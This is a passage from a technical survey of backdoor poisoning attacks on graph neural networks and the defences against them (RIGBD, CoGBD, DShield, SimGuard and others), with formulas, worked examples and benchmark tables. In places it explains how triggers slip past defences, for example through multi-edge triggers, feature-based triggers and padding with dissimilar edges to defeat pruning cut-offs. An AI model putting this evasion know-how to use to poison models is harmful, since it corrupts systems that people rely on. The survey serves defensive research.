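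The evidence that MAD beats DMGNN is also weak. The DMGNN results in MAD's comparison are identical to those Sui and colleagues reported, although the two papers use different budgets and architectures.

### Triggers that are too much alike

Each of DPGBA's trigger nodes looks typical on its own, but, as mentioned earlier, their features are almost identical. SimGuard turns the logic of OD round and treats this excessive similarity as the warning sign:

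1. Group the nodes by their features with DBSCAN, a clustering method that finds dense groups and leaves scattered points alone. With the default settings, a group forms around a node when at least ten nodes, itself included, lie within a distance of 0.01.
2. Within each group, compute the variance of the nodes' numbers of edges. If it is almost zero, mark the whole group as triggers.
3. Train an autoencoder on the remaining nodes, and take the 10% of nodes with the lowest errors as a reference set of clean nodes.
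4. Score every node by its average distance from the reference set, sort the scores, and find the largest gap between neighbouring scores. Mark all nodes above the gap as triggers.
5. Train a detector to separate the marked nodes from the reference set, and run it on every new node and its attachments.

Step 4 exists for UGBA, whose triggers vary too much to form dense groups. The score is

$$G(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\lVert x - y_i \rVert_1}{\lVert x \rVert_1 + \lVert y_i \rVert_1}$$

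where $y_1$ to $y_m$ are the reference nodes. Against a single reference node (1, 1), an ordinary node (1, 2) scores $1/5 = 0.2$ and the trigger node (10, 20) scores $28/32 \approx 0.88$. Liu and colleagues present this as another measure of over-similarity, but a high score means that a node is *far* from clean nodes. Against UGBA, SimGuard thus works much like an ordinary outlier detector, except that it looks for a gap instead of deleting a fixed share.

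That rule is better than a fixed 3% when the graph contains triggers. More than 90% of the nodes that SimGuard marked during training were real triggers in nearly every test, and it missed almost none. But a sorted list of scores always has a largest gap, so on a clean graph step 4 would still mark at least one node, and step 5 would train a detector on false examples. An owner should check the size of the gap before continuing.

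SimGuard reduced the ASR of GTA and UGBA to between 0% and 5.8% on the four usual datasets. Clean accuracy hardly fell, and was often higher than that of the undefended model because SimGuard had removed the triggers and their influence. On Cora under GTA, for example, it rose from 75.2% to 84.4%.

DPGBA had an ASR of 86.1% on Flickr after the defence, which would normally suggest that the defence had failed completely. Liu and colleagues explain that the model is so inaccurate on Flickr that it puts most of these nodes in the target class even without a trigger. They support this with the recovery rate, the share of attacked nodes that return to the prediction they had before the attack, which was 99.8%. The explanation is plausible, but it means that the attack had raised the share of nodes in the target class by only about one percentage point, so the test provides little information about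 either the attack or the defence. The formula they print for the recovery rate also cannot be the one they used, because it counts only nodes outside the target class, which would limit the rate here to 14%.

SimGuard depends on attackers using generators that produce repetitive output. It is limited to triggers that consist of added nodes, which excludes attacks such as SPEAR that alter existing ones. The default of ten nodes per group also suggests that a very small attack could stay below the limit, although SimGuard did find triggers on Cora with only ten poisoned nodes.

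### Testing which edges decide the prediction

A trigger has to change the model's prediction, whatever it looks like. DMGNN therefore looks for counterfactual explanations, the smallest changes to an input that would reverse the model's decision. In the first section's example, removing the trigger neighbour lowers the node's average from 0.67 back to 0.2, below the class boundary of 0.5, and reverses the decision. Removing the ordinary neighbour with the value 0.3 instead raises the average to 0.74 and leaves the decision unchanged.

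Trying every combination of edges would take far too long in a real graph, so Sui and colleagues train a network to propose changes. They add and delete edges at random, then train the network to restore a graph that resembles the original but receives a different prediction. The training lowers

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_c + \mathcal{L}_d, \qquad \mathcal{L}_c = -\log(1 - p)$$

averaged over many noisy graphs. Here $p$ is the probability that the classifier still gives to its original prediction, and $\mathcal{L}_d$ grows as the restored graph departs from the original. If $p$ is 0.95, $\mathcal{L}_c$ is about 3.0, and if $p$ falls to 0.10, it is about 0.1. Sui and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1.

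The defender does not know the target class, so they test each class in turn. They take the edges that explain the model's predictions of that class and add them to nodes of other classes. If those nodes consistently switch to the class being tested, it is probably the target class, because ordinary features of a class should not have such a uniform effect.

One node can have several explanations, and deleting all of them would destroy genuine edges. To narrow them down, DMGNN refines small random graphs until the classifier assigns them to the target class with a confidence of 0.9. It then deletes the candidate explanation whose removal makes the model most confident in another class.

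With 3% of the training set poisoned, DMGNN reduced the ASR of GTA, UGBA and DPGBA to between 0.5% and 2.5%. Clean accuracy fell by up to 3.4 points, more than with MAD or SimGuard. Both stages were necessary. Without the term $\mathcal{L}_c$, DPGBA's ASR on OGB-arxiv was still 71.8%. Without the narrowing-down step, the ASR fell, but accuracy on PubMed was more than 20% lower because the method deleted too much.

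Such an accuracy loss is the clearest sign that DMGNN is removing real explanations along with triggers. Other failures would be harder to detect. DMGNN changes only edges, so it cannot remove a trigger in a node's own features. Zhao and colleagues also argue that it cannot handle clean-label attacks, because removing the trigger from a correctly labelled node may not change its prediction.

### Fine-pruning: deleting neurons

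In research on backdoors, "pruning" can also mean deleting parts of the trained model. Fine-pruning, a defence that began with image classifiers, removes neurons, the units that make up each layer of a network, and leaves the graph unchanged. Some neurons may respond only to the trigger and stay inactive on clean data, so the defender runs clean examples through the model and deletes the neurons with the lowest average activation. The defender then briefly retrains the model on clean examples to repair the damage.

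The examples must be clean. Suppose a neuron has an average activation of 0.02 on clean graphs and 2.0 on graphs with a trigger. If 5 of the defender's 100 graphs contain the trigger, the neuron's average rises to about 0.12, and a useful neuron with an average of 0.05 is pruned before it. Retraining on examples with false labels would then strengthen the backdoor. OD, MAD, SimGuard and DMGNN do not need clean examples because they work directly on the poisoned data.

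In node classification, trusted data are especially hard to get. An owner who has checked a node's label must also verify everything within two edges of it. An owner who could verify 5% of the 270 labelled nodes in a Cora-sized graph would have only about 13 trusted nodes, or two per class.

The available tests concern other tasks. Khan, Miah and Bi (2026), in *BadImplant*, attacked graph classification with three triggers at once, each with its own target class, and gave the defender between 5% and 10% of the dataset as clean examples. As they deleted more neurons, the model lost its usefulness before it lost the backdoor:

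| Dataset | Clean accuracy before (%) | Clean accuracy after heavy pruning (%) | Average ASR after heavy pruning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.5 | below 40 | above 90 |
| CIFAR-10 | 51.8 | about 38 | above 80 |
| ENZYMES | 55.8 | below 35 | above 80 |
| Reddit-Multi-12k | 49.1 | about half | above 80 |
| Reddit-Multi-5k | 56.3 | about half | above 80 |

"About half" here means half the earlier accuracy. A model that gave every graph the same label could not produce these ASRs, because the attack would succeed for at most one of the three target classes and the ASR would average about 33%. The model's output still depended on the trigger, so the backdoor must have relied on neurons that were also active on clean graphs.

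However, Khan and colleagues reversed the usual order by retraining first and deleting neurons afterwards, so no retraining followed to recover the accuracy lost through the deletions. Their results are good evidence that the backdoor survives the loss of inactive neurons, but the drop in accuracy they report is probably larger than pruning in the usual order would cause.

Retraining on clean data did little by itself in a test on graph diffusion models, which generate new graphs, such as molecules, by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. In *Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models*, Wang, Karim and colleagues (2025) trained such models to produce chemically invalid molecules whenever generation starts from noise chosen by the attacker. The ASR here is the share of molecules generated from that noise that are invalid. Another 100 rounds of training on clean graphs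 lowered it only from 100% to 99% on the QM9 dataset, from 87% to 82% on MOSES, and from 85% to 82% on GuacaMol. On the last two datasets, 15% to 17% of the unattacked models' molecules were also invalid, so nearly all of the backdoor's effect remained.

Wang and colleagues then gave the defender some graphs that contained the trigger and retrained the model to treat them as ordinary ones. This worked slightly better, with ASRs of 99%, 75% and 78%, but the defender must already have found the trigger. They conclude that existing defences based on retraining or deleting neurons do not easily remove their backdoor. Their attacker is stronger than the one in most of the literature on node classification, because the attacker controls the data, the model's training and the noise the model starts from.

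## Identifying poisoned nodes and retraining the model

Deleting every trigger from the training graph does not always stop an attack. *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* removed all of DPGBA's triggers from the training data, trained an ordinary GCN on the rest, and attached triggers to the test nodes. The model still assigned 34.72% of the triggered Cora nodes to the target class, compared with 14.29% expected by chance among seven classes. On OGB-arxiv, the figures were 5.4% and 2.5%.

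These triggers work without a backdoor because they resemble the usual neighbours of the target class. If a paper cites three papers that look like robotics papers, any GNN is more likely to classify it as robotics. The chance figures are rough baselines, since classes differ in size. A better baseline would be the share of these nodes that the model assigns to the target class before they get a trigger.

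*DShield*, by Yu, Ma and colleagues, reports a similar test with five other attacks, counting only nodes from outside the target class. Models trained on trigger-free graphs misclassified 8% to 9.5% of the triggered nodes on Cora and less than 5% on Flickr and OGB-arxiv. On PubMed, the figure was about 40% for four of the five attacks. An ASR of 40% on PubMed after a defence may therefore mean that the backdoor is completely gone. To get a much lower ASR, the owner has to detect triggers on new nodes or train the model to resist them. The defences in this section take the second approach.

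### RIGBD: deleting edges to see which predictions change

RIGBD, the defence that *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* proposes, looks for the poisoned nodes instead of the triggers. It relies on the fact that a poisoned node's prediction depends heavily on the edge to its trigger. The steps are:

1. Train a GCN on the poisoned graph, false labels included, but leave out each node's link to itself.
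2. Delete every edge with probability $\beta$ and record how the predictions change. Repeat this $K$ times, starting from the full graph each time. If a node loses all its neighbours in one round, restore them for that round.
3. Score each labelled node by the total change in its prediction.
4. Sort the nodes by score. The label of the top node is taken as the target class.
5. Go down the list until two nodes in a row have some other label. Every node above that pair is a suspect.
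6. Train a new model that learns the ordinary labels but lowers the probability of the target class for the suspects.

The score in step 3 is

$$s(i) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{KL}(p_i, p_i^k)$$

where $p_i$ holds the node's class probabilities on the full graph and $p_i^k$ holds them in round $k$. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Suppose there are two classes and a poisoned node goes from (0.95, 0.05) to (0.10, 0.90) when it loses its trigger. That round adds about 2.0 to its score. A clean node that goes from (0.90, 0.10) to (0.85, 0.15) adds only 0.01.

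As an example of step 5, suppose the labels in sorted order are B, B, B, A, B, B, C, A. The target class is B, and the search stops at the C because another non-B label follows it. The first six nodes, including the one labelled A, are suspects. Unlike outlier detection, this rule does not require the defender to guess the attack budget.

The rule also limits the loss of accuracy on a clean graph, where the labels near the top of the list are mixed. If labels came in random order, the rule would pick about three suspects on average with three equally common classes, and about one with forty. On six clean graphs, RIGBD lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points. A list of one to three suspects therefore means that RIGBD has found nothing, and the owner cannot tell whether the graph is clean or contains a kind of attack that RIGBD misses.

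An attack with several target classes would probably be one of those. EUMC has seven target classes, so the poisoned nodes at the top of the list would themselves have mixed labels, and the search would usually stop after one or two.

### How many rounds are needed

A trigger with a single edge to the poisoned node survives one round with probability $1-\beta$. At the recommended settings, $\beta = 0.5$ and $K = 20$, the probability that it survives every round is

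$$(1 - 0.5)^{20} \approx 0.00000095$$

or about one in a million. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $K = 2$, the probability of losing the edge at least once is only $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$. RIGBD found 17.4% of DPGBA's poisoned nodes on OGB-arxiv at those settings, so it caught nearly every node whose trigger edge it happened to delete.

The restoration in step 2 makes some nodes harder to test. If a poisoned node has one genuine neighbour, a round is useful only when it deletes the trigger edge and keeps the genuine one, which happens a quarter of the time at $\beta = 0.5$. Twenty rounds still expose 99.7% of such nodes. But a poisoned node whose only neighbour is its trigger gets the edge back every time, so RIGBD cannot expose it.

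More trigger edges also help the attacker, because a round must delete all of them at once to disconnect the trigger. With $m$ edges, the probability that at least one round does this is $1 - (1 - \beta^m)^K$. At the recommended settings, it is 99.7% for two edges, 93% for three and 47% for five. Deleting edges one at a time would never disconnect a trigger attached by two edges. In the tests, this simpler method worked about as well as RIGBD against single-edge triggers but failed against double-edge ones. It also took 42.56 seconds on OGB-arxiv, compared with 0.09 seconds for ten rounds of random deletion.

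At the recommended settings, RIGBD found 84.9% of the nodes poisoned by GTA on OGB-arxiv, 90.5% of those poisoned by DPGBA and 95.6% of those poisoned by UGBA. The 4% to 15% it missed must have reacted too weakly to losing their triggers to rank above the cut-off. At least 90% of the nodes it flagged were poisoned.

### What the theorems establish

*Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* calls the method "theoretically guaranteed", but the guarantee is limited because its three theorems assume that a node's features depend only on its class, that the features are independent of one another, and that no value exceeds some limit $B$.

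Under these assumptions, Theorem 1 states that deleting random edges leaves the expected output of one layer unchanged for a clean node. This is why RIGBD leaves out each node's link to itself. If the self-link were included in a plain average, the features of a node with ten neighbours would have a weight of 1/11, rising to 1/6 if the edges to five neighbours were deleted. Without the self-link, the neighbours' average stays the same in expectation. The proof replaces the random number of remaining edges with its expected value, so the result is only approximate for the GCN's real weights.

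Theorem 2 limits how far a single round can move a clean node's output from its expected value, in a graph where all nodes have equally many neighbours:

$$P(\text{distance} \ge t) \le 2M \exp\left(-\frac{n t^2}{2\rho^2 B^2 M}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of neighbours left, $M$ is the number of features and $\rho$ is the largest factor by which the layer's weights can stretch a vector. OGB-arxiv has 128 features. With $\rho$, $B$ and $t$ all equal to 1, the right-hand side falls below 1 only if more than about 1,400 neighbours remain. An average node in the training graph starts with about eleven, so the bound is uninformative for most nodes.

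Theorem 3 states that a single trigger edge disappears $K\beta$ times on average, which follows directly from the set-up. None of the theorems proves that a poisoned node's prediction changes when it loses its trigger. The evidence for this comes from experiments, which support it well for triggers made of added nodes.

### Training against the target label

In step 6, RIGBD lowers the following quantity, where $S$ is the set of suspects, $L$ is the set of labelled nodes, and $p_t(v)$ is the probability that the new model gives to the target class for node $v$:

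$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{v \in S} \log p_t(v) + \sum_{v \in L \setminus S} \mathrm{CE}(v)$$

CE is cross-entropy, the ordinary training loss. The suspected nodes keep their triggers, so the model learns that a node with a trigger does not belong to the target class.

This matters most when detection is poor. At the weak settings of $\beta = 0.1$ and $K = 2$, deleting the few suspects left the ASR at about 80%. Training the model against the target label on the same suspects lowered it to 1.86%.

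The paper's explanation is that RIGBD finds the most effective triggers, so the ones it misses matter less. This explanation does not fit these settings well, because chance largely determined which triggers RIGBD found. There were about 98 suspects and 467 missed nodes that still had false labels. If the model responded to all the triggers in the same way, the missed nodes would outweigh the suspects in the loss as printed. The result is easier to understand if the code averages each sum separately, which would give the suspects a combined weight of 1 and the missed nodes only about 0.03 if a tenth of the training nodes had labels. Anyone who reimplements RIGBD should check this, because it could determine whether the defence works.

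With the recommended settings, the ASR of GTA, UGBA and DPGBA was at most 0.34% on six datasets, and clean accuracy was at most 1.1 points below the undefended model's. RIGBD was about as effective with GraphSAGE and GAT and against one-node triggers. On Wisconsin, Cornell and Texas, the small low-homophily graphs mentioned earlier, it lowered DPGBA's ASR to between 0% and 3.7%, but detection was less reliable. On Texas, it found 80% of the poisoned nodes, and 30% of the nodes it flagged were clean.

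RIGBD's ASR of 0.01% on Cora is far below the 34.72% of a model that had never seen a trigger. The defended model has learned to treat triggers as evidence against the target class, which could create a new weakness. In the earlier example of a platform that looks for malicious users, the attacker's target class is "malicious". After RIGBD, the trigger would count as evidence that an account is *not* malicious, and the attacker could attach it to fraudulent accounts. This side effect seems to be untested. A model's owner could check for it by attaching known triggers to nodes that truly belong to the target class and measuring how many the model still classifies correctly.

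Deleting random edges only when the model makes predictions is much less effective. Randomised smoothing does this many times and combines the results. When it deleted half of the edges, the three attacks still had an ASR of 40% to 58% in most tests. Deleting 80% of them lowered the ASR to between 23% and 38%, but clean accuracy on Cora fell to about 66%.

### Why SPEAR gets through

SPEAR writes its trigger into the node's own features, so RIGBD has no trigger edge to delete. RIGBD's detection model is also badly suited to this attack because it leaves out the node's link to itself, so the altered features can affect the node's prediction only by passing to a neighbour and back.

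Pan, Chen and colleagues tested SPEAR against several defences, including GNNGuard and ABL. GNNGuard reduces the influence of edges between dissimilar nodes during training. ABL, which comes from image classification, looks for the examples that a model learns fastest. The table gives the ASR (%).

| Defence | Cora | PubMed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3 | 92.8 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
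| Prune | 99.6 | 95.4 | 95.9 | 98.9 |
| OD | 99.4 | 90.0 | 90.4 | 72.6 |
| Randomised smoothing | 85.6 | 87.1 | 96.8 | 83.3 |
| GNNGuard | 52.6 | 70.1 | 44.9 | 97.5 |
| ABL | 97.1 | 93.1 | 20.0 | 95.1 |
| RIGBD | 62.3 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| CoGBD | 0.0 | 7.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

RIGBD had almost no effect except on Cora, and clean accuracy stayed normal throughout, so a model's owner would have had no warning that the defence had failed. CoGBD, which Pan and colleagues propose in the same paper, is the only defence in the table that stopped SPEAR on all four datasets.

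### CoGBD: comparing a node with its neighbourhood

CoGBD looks for nodes whose features do not fit their surroundings. Pan and colleagues call this fit feature-based homophily and measure it as the similarity between a node's features and the combined features of its neighbours. Poisoned nodes had lower average similarity than clean nodes for all four attacks on all four datasets. For example, UGBA's poisoned nodes on OGB-arxiv averaged 0.71, compared with 0.83 for clean nodes.

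The defender first trains an autoencoder on the poisoned graph. From its compressed version of each node, it reconstructs the node's features $x_i$ as $\hat{x}_i$ and its neighbourhood's combined features $m_i$ as $\hat{m}_i$. The error for each node is

$$e_i = \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert^2 + \alpha_1 \lVert m_i - \hat{m}_i \rVert^2 + \alpha_2 \lVert x_i - \hat{m}_i \rVert^2$$

and training lowers the sum of these errors. The last term grows when a node differs from the neighbourhood that the autoencoder expects it to have.

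A clean node might have features (1, 2) and neighbours whose features average (1, 1.8). If the autoencoder reconstructs both as (1, 1.9) and both weights are 1, the error is 0.03. If an attacker changes the node's features to (3, −1), the autoencoder might reconstruct them as (1.5, 1) and the neighbourhood average as (1, 1.7). The three error terms are then 6.25, 0.01 and 11.29.

The procedure continues as follows:

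1. Flag the nodes with the highest errors, by default 3% of the graph.
2. Treat flagged nodes without labels as possible trigger nodes and delete their edges.
3. Treat flagged nodes with labels as possible poisoned nodes, and keep them.
4. Train the final model to fit the ordinary labels and to move away from the labels of the suspects.

Since many suspects are clean, step 4 weights every node by how suspicious it is:

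$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{v_i \in L} (1 - s_i)^a\, \mathrm{CE}(v_i) - \lambda \sum_{v_i \in S} s_i^{\,b}\, \mathrm{CE}(v_i)$$

The exponents $a$ and $b$ are fixed, and a $\lambda$ of 0.1 usually gave the best balance between ASR and accuracy. The score $s_i$ should be near 1 for a node with a large error, but the printed formula has the wrong sign:

$$s_i = \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(-\frac{e_i - \mu_e}{\tau \sigma_e}\right)$$

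Here $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ are the mean and standard deviation of the errors, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the score changes. With $\tau = 0.5$, a node two standard deviations above the mean gets a score of 0.02 as printed and 0.98 without the minus sign, so the printed formula would give the most suspicious labels almost full weight. The paper also defines $m_i$ as a sum over neighbours in one place and describes it as an average in another. A sum would give every well-connected node a large error, so the average is the safer reading.

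### How well CoGBD works, and which parts matter

With CoGBD, the ASR of GTA, UGBA and DPGBA was at most 2.9%. On graphs without an attack, CoGBD lowered accuracy by less than 0.9 points, even though it always flags some clean nodes. Pan and colleagues removed its parts one at a time on OGB-arxiv. The table gives the ASR (%) before the slash and clean accuracy (%) after it.

| Version | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA | SPEAR |
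|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CoGBD | 0.0 / 65.1 | 2.9 / 65.4 | 0.1 / 66.0 | 0.0 / 67.2 |
| Without the node term | 0.0 / 64.4 | 55.7 / 64.6 | 0.1 / 65.8 | 0.0 / 66.4 |
| Without the neighbourhood term | 0.1 / 64.6 | 42.7 / 64.3 | 78.5 / 65.6 | 0.7 / 66.9 |
| Without the node-to-neighbourhood term | 23.0 / 64.5 | 54.2 / 64.7 | 79.3 / 65.7 | 0.0 / 66.3 |
| Without the suspicion weights | 0.2 / 60.5 | 2.2 / 63.6 | 4.4 / 63.4 | 0.3 / 63.9 |

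SPEAR is the easiest of the four attacks for CoGBD to stop, since any two of the three terms are enough. Stopping UGBA takes all three. The suspicion weights mainly protect accuracy, which falls by 1.8 to 4.6 points without them.

The share of nodes to flag is as hard to choose as it is for outlier detection. On OGB-arxiv, the default of 3% is about 4,100 nodes, so if SPEAR poisons 565, at least 86% of the flagged nodes are clean. On Cora, 3% is only about 69 nodes, but Pan and colleagues report finding 80% of UGBA's poisoned nodes and 71% of its trigger nodes, which would be about 117 nodes. They must have flagged more than 3% there and for some of their PubMed results. An owner who uses 3% on a small graph should not expect the published detection rates.

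Flagging too many nodes can also do harm. With 10% flagged on OGB-arxiv, CoGBD found all of GTA's poisoned nodes and trigger nodes, but the ASR was 24.4%, compared with zero at 8% or less. With 1% flagged, it found all of UGBA's trigger nodes and none of its poisoned nodes, and the ASR was still zero. Deleting triggers can therefore be enough when the defender finds them all and nothing else has trained the model to respond to them. For DPGBA, CoGBD found only 18% of the trigger nodes and 53% of the poisoned nodes at 1%, but the ASR also fell to zero, so much of the drop must have come from training against the suspects' labels.

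### Does every effective attack lower the fit?

Pan and colleagues state as a theorem that any effective backdoor attack gives poisoned nodes a lower average feature-based homophily than clean nodes, which would mean that no attacker could avoid leaving the trace CoGBD looks for. But the proof assumes its conclusion. For attacks that add nodes, it assumes that the new neighbours lower homophily by some margin. For attacks that change features, it assumes that moving a node towards the target class moves it away from its neighbourhood. It also assumes that the attacker has no reason to make other changes that would restore homophily, which is false for an attacker who knows about the defence.

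A small counterexample shows that the statement does not hold in general. Suppose a node has features (1, 0.4) and one neighbour with features (1, 0), and a model averages them and chooses class B when the second value exceeds 0.3. The average is (1, 0.2), so the node is not in class B. Attaching a trigger node with features (1, 0.8) raises the second value to $(0.4 + 0 + 0.8)/3 = 0.4$, which moves the node to class B. Its neighbours now average (1, 0.4), the same as its own features, so the similarity has risen from 0.93 to 1. An attacker could also poison nodes that are already unusually similar to their neighbours, and their similarity might still be above the average for clean nodes after a small drop.

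The theorem is therefore best read as describing the four attacks that Pan and colleagues measured. One of them, UGBA, makes its trigger nodes resemble the nodes they attach to, which narrowed but did not close the gap between trigger nodes and clean nodes. Homophily cannot fully explain CoGBD's success even against these four attacks, because CoGBD found every one of SPEAR's poisoned nodes on Flickr, where they fit their surroundings almost as well as clean nodes do. CoGBD uses distances instead of cosine similarity in its error, so it probably detected unusually large feature values.

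### DShield: comparing two models

DShield, by Yu and colleagues, also defends against clean-label attacks, to which RIGBD is poorly suited for the same reason as DMGNN. To detect false labels, DShield compares a model trained on the labels with a self-supervised model, which learns from the graph without labels. For example, a poisoned node and a genuine member of the target class might be at distance 1 in the first model and 9 in the second. The difference of 8 is a sign of poisoning, because the false label has pulled the two nodes together in the first model. Two genuine members might be at distances 1 and 2, a difference of only 1.

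For clean-label attacks, DShield compares which features drive each node's prediction, because poisoned nodes tend to rely on the same altered features. It combines the two comparisons, looks for one large cluster among the nodes with each label, and treats nodes outside that cluster as suspects. It then treats classes with unusually suspicious outlying nodes as target classes and trains the final model against the suspects' labels in these classes only. The printed rule for choosing target classes has its inequality reversed and would select the classes that look normal.

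With a GCN, DShield reduced the ASR of GTA and UGBA to less than 4% on all four datasets, and that of two clean-label attacks to 8.1% or less. There is no published test of DShield against SPEAR, but DShield reduced the ASR of EBA, an older attack that also combines altered features with false labels, to less than 3%. The ASR of SBA was still 35.9% on PubMed, but this may not be a failure, since clean models had an ASR of about 40% there under most of the attacks Yu and colleagues tried.

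DShield reduces clean accuracy more than RIGBD or CoGBD do. Against DPGBA, it lowered the ASR from 96.2% to 2.7% on Cora and from 87.4% to zero on PubMed, but clean accuracy fell by 6.3 and 3.6 points. It is also slow, taking about 20 minutes on OGB-arxiv, or three minutes with a faster software library.

DShield assumes that at least half of the labels in every class are genuine. Yu and colleagues poisoned 160 nodes on OGB-arxiv, few enough to meet this assumption in a class of average size. But if only a tenth of the training nodes have labels, an average class has about 340 labeled nodes, and the 565 poisoned nodes in the tests by Pan and colleagues would form the majority. DShield would then probably mistake the poisoned nodes for the normal cluster and train the model against the genuine ones.

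## Settings that change the measured result

DShield may work against 160 poisoned nodes but fail against 565 on the same graph, so its measured success depends on how many nodes the tester poisons. Several other settings matter as much, and papers often mention them only in an appendix.

### Where the pruning cut-off falls

A tester can define the cut-off for edge pruning as a share of the edges (deleting the least similar 10%) or as a similarity value (deleting every edge below 0.8). In a made-up graph with 1,000 genuine edges, 100 have a similarity below 0.80 and another 30 lie between 0.80 and 0.82. An attacker attaches a trigger with an edge of similarity 0.81, which is higher than the similarity of 115 genuine edges.

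| Cut-off | Edges deleted | The trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | 100 | survives |
| Below 0.82 | 131 | loses its connection |
| Lowest 10% | 100 | survives |
| Lowest 12% | 120 | loses its connection |

Now suppose the attacker also adds 50 crude trigger edges with a similarity of 0.30. The fixed cut-off of 0.82 still removes the edge at 0.81. The lowest 12% is now 126 edges, but the crude edges account for 50 of those. The edge at 0.81 is now 166th from the bottom, so it survives. Adding dissimilar edges therefore lowers the similarity an edge needs to survive a share-based cut-off.

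The weakness of a fixed value is that it doesn't carry over from one graph to another. Pan and Chen found average similarities of 0.18 on Cora and 0.83 on OGB-arxiv, so a cut-off of 0.5 would probably delete most edges in Cora and few in OGB-arxiv.

The result also depends on the margin between the cut-off and UGBA's similarity threshold $T$. In the tests by Dai and colleagues, this margin was only about 0.1 on Flickr and close to zero on OGB-arxiv, so a slightly stricter cut-off might have caught many more triggers, though it would also have removed an unknown number of genuine edges. On Cora, the cut-off would have had to rise from 0.1 to about 0.5 to have a similar effect.

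Dai and colleagues probably chose $T$ with the pruning defence in mind. They selected it by a search on validation data, but do not say whether pruning was active during the search. The similarity penalty only restricts the trigger, so a search for the highest undefended ASR would be unlikely to favour a strict $T$. Their sensitivity test also scored each value of $T$ by the ASR under Prune+LD. The published ASRs after pruning are therefore probably those of an attack tuned against one particular cut-off.

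A defender would learn more from a test that varies the pruning cut-off against a fixed attack than from one that varies the attack against a fixed cut-off. The test would record the attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy at each cut-off. The papers that introduced UGBA, DPGBA and RIGBD do not include this test.

Tuning the attack can also change the result. Yang and colleagues tuned their attacks for strong performance before applying any defence. With UGBA, this could weaken the similarity penalty and make pruning look more effective than it is. That evidently did not happen in their tests, since UGBA's ASR after pruning was still above 91% on every dataset.

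### Pruning the training graph, the test graph or both

Pruning the training graph keeps the model from learning the trigger, while pruning the test graph disconnects the trigger when the attacker uses it. Their measured results differ most when pruning catches most but not all triggers.

Suppose it catches nine in ten at either stage. In the budget test by Dai and colleagues on OGB-arxiv, GTA's ASR was 82.7% with 800 poisoned nodes and 37.4% with 80. These figures give a rough estimate for each option, if one assumes that the surviving triggers are as strong as the others and ignores the false labels that pruning leaves behind:

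| Where the owner prunes | Triggers in training | Triggers that still work at test time | Estimated ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 800 | all | 83% |
| Training graph only | 80 | all | 37% |
| Test graph only | 800 | one in ten | 8% |
| Both | 80 | one in ten | 4% |

Pruning only the training graph is the weakest option unless it removes nearly all the triggers. Even then, it doesn't stop triggers that work on a model without a backdoor.

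Papers differ on when they apply these defenses. Zhang and Dai ran outlier detection both before training and at test time. Yang and colleagues ran outlier detection and pruning only before training, though they note that both can also run at test time. Dai and colleagues do not specify when they pruned. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, outlier detection reduced UGBA's ASR only to 57.4% on Cora and 52.3% on PubMed. A second pass at test time might have lowered these figures considerably. It would probably have helped less against GTA, whose ASR on those two graphs did not fall at all, which suggests that the detector missed most of GTA's triggers. A test that changes only the stage would show how much it affects the results.

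Pruning a fixed share of edges can fail at test time because it removes too few of them. On Cora, the tester holds out about 542 nodes and attaches triggers to 271 of them. If the held-out nodes form a separate graph, it contains only about 4% of the original edges, or 217. Triggers made of three nodes in a chain add $271 \times 3 = 813$ edges, so pruning 10% removes 103 edges, too few to disconnect all 271 triggers even if every deletion disconnects one. If the held-out nodes rejoin the training graph, 10% is about 624 edges, which could be enough. A tester can avoid the problem by reusing the similarity value found on the training graph as the cut-off.

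Separating the test graph also makes triggers stronger because, as with sparsification, test nodes have fewer neighbours and the trigger carries more weight. *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* describes splitting each dataset into two disjoint graphs. If that description is literal, the average Cora test node has 0.8 neighbours instead of four.

### The attack budget

More poisoned nodes usually mean a higher ASR without a defence, but also lower clean accuracy. *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* varied the budget of DPGBA on Cora:

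| Poisoned nodes | ASR, no defence (%) | Clean accuracy, no defence (%) | ASR after RIGBD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 87.8 | 84.8 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 92.6 | 84.4 | 0.00 |
| 40 | 93.5 | 83.7 | 0.02 |
| 80 | 96.5 | 82.2 | 0.10 |
| 160 | 99.1 | 80.0 | 0.10 |

The largest budget costs the undefended model nearly five points of accuracy, which a defence can win back, as SimGuard did on Cora.

A larger budget can also make an attack easier to stop. Yang and colleagues propose PRAETORIAN, a defence that looks for nodes that are unusually easy to reconstruct from their neighbours or that have an unusually strong effect on their neighbours' predictions. They tested it against a version of DPGBA with one-node triggers and true labels. After the defence, the ASR was 18.1% with ten poisoned nodes, 15.8% with twenty and 0.4% with forty. PRAETORIAN detected only 26% of the trigger nodes with ten poisoned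 nodes and about 60% with forty, probably because a repeated pattern is easier to detect. Testing only a large budget can therefore make a defence look more effective than it is, so it is worth also testing the smallest budget at which the undefended attack still works.

### Trigger size and attachment edges

Dai and colleagues varied UGBA's trigger size on OGB-arxiv, and Yang and colleagues varied DPGBA's trigger size on Cora with ten poisoned nodes. The figures are attack success rates (%).

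| Nodes per trigger | UGBA, no defence | UGBA, Prune | UGBA, Prune+LD | DPGBA, no defence | DPGBA, PRAETORIAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.0 | 77.7 | 65.2 | 74.8 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 98.9 | 94.5 | 94.0 | 86.2 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 94.4 | 95.1 | 92.4 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 98.9 | 94.6 | 94.2 | 95.5 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 97.8 | 93.8 | 89.0 | 97.3 | 0.0 |

Unlike UGBA, DPGBA keeps improving as the trigger grows to five nodes. A tester who used only one-node triggers would overrate Prune+LD. Small differences in the table mean little, because the three-node ASR under Prune+LD is 95.1% here but 91.0% in the same paper's main results, even though the set-up should be the same.

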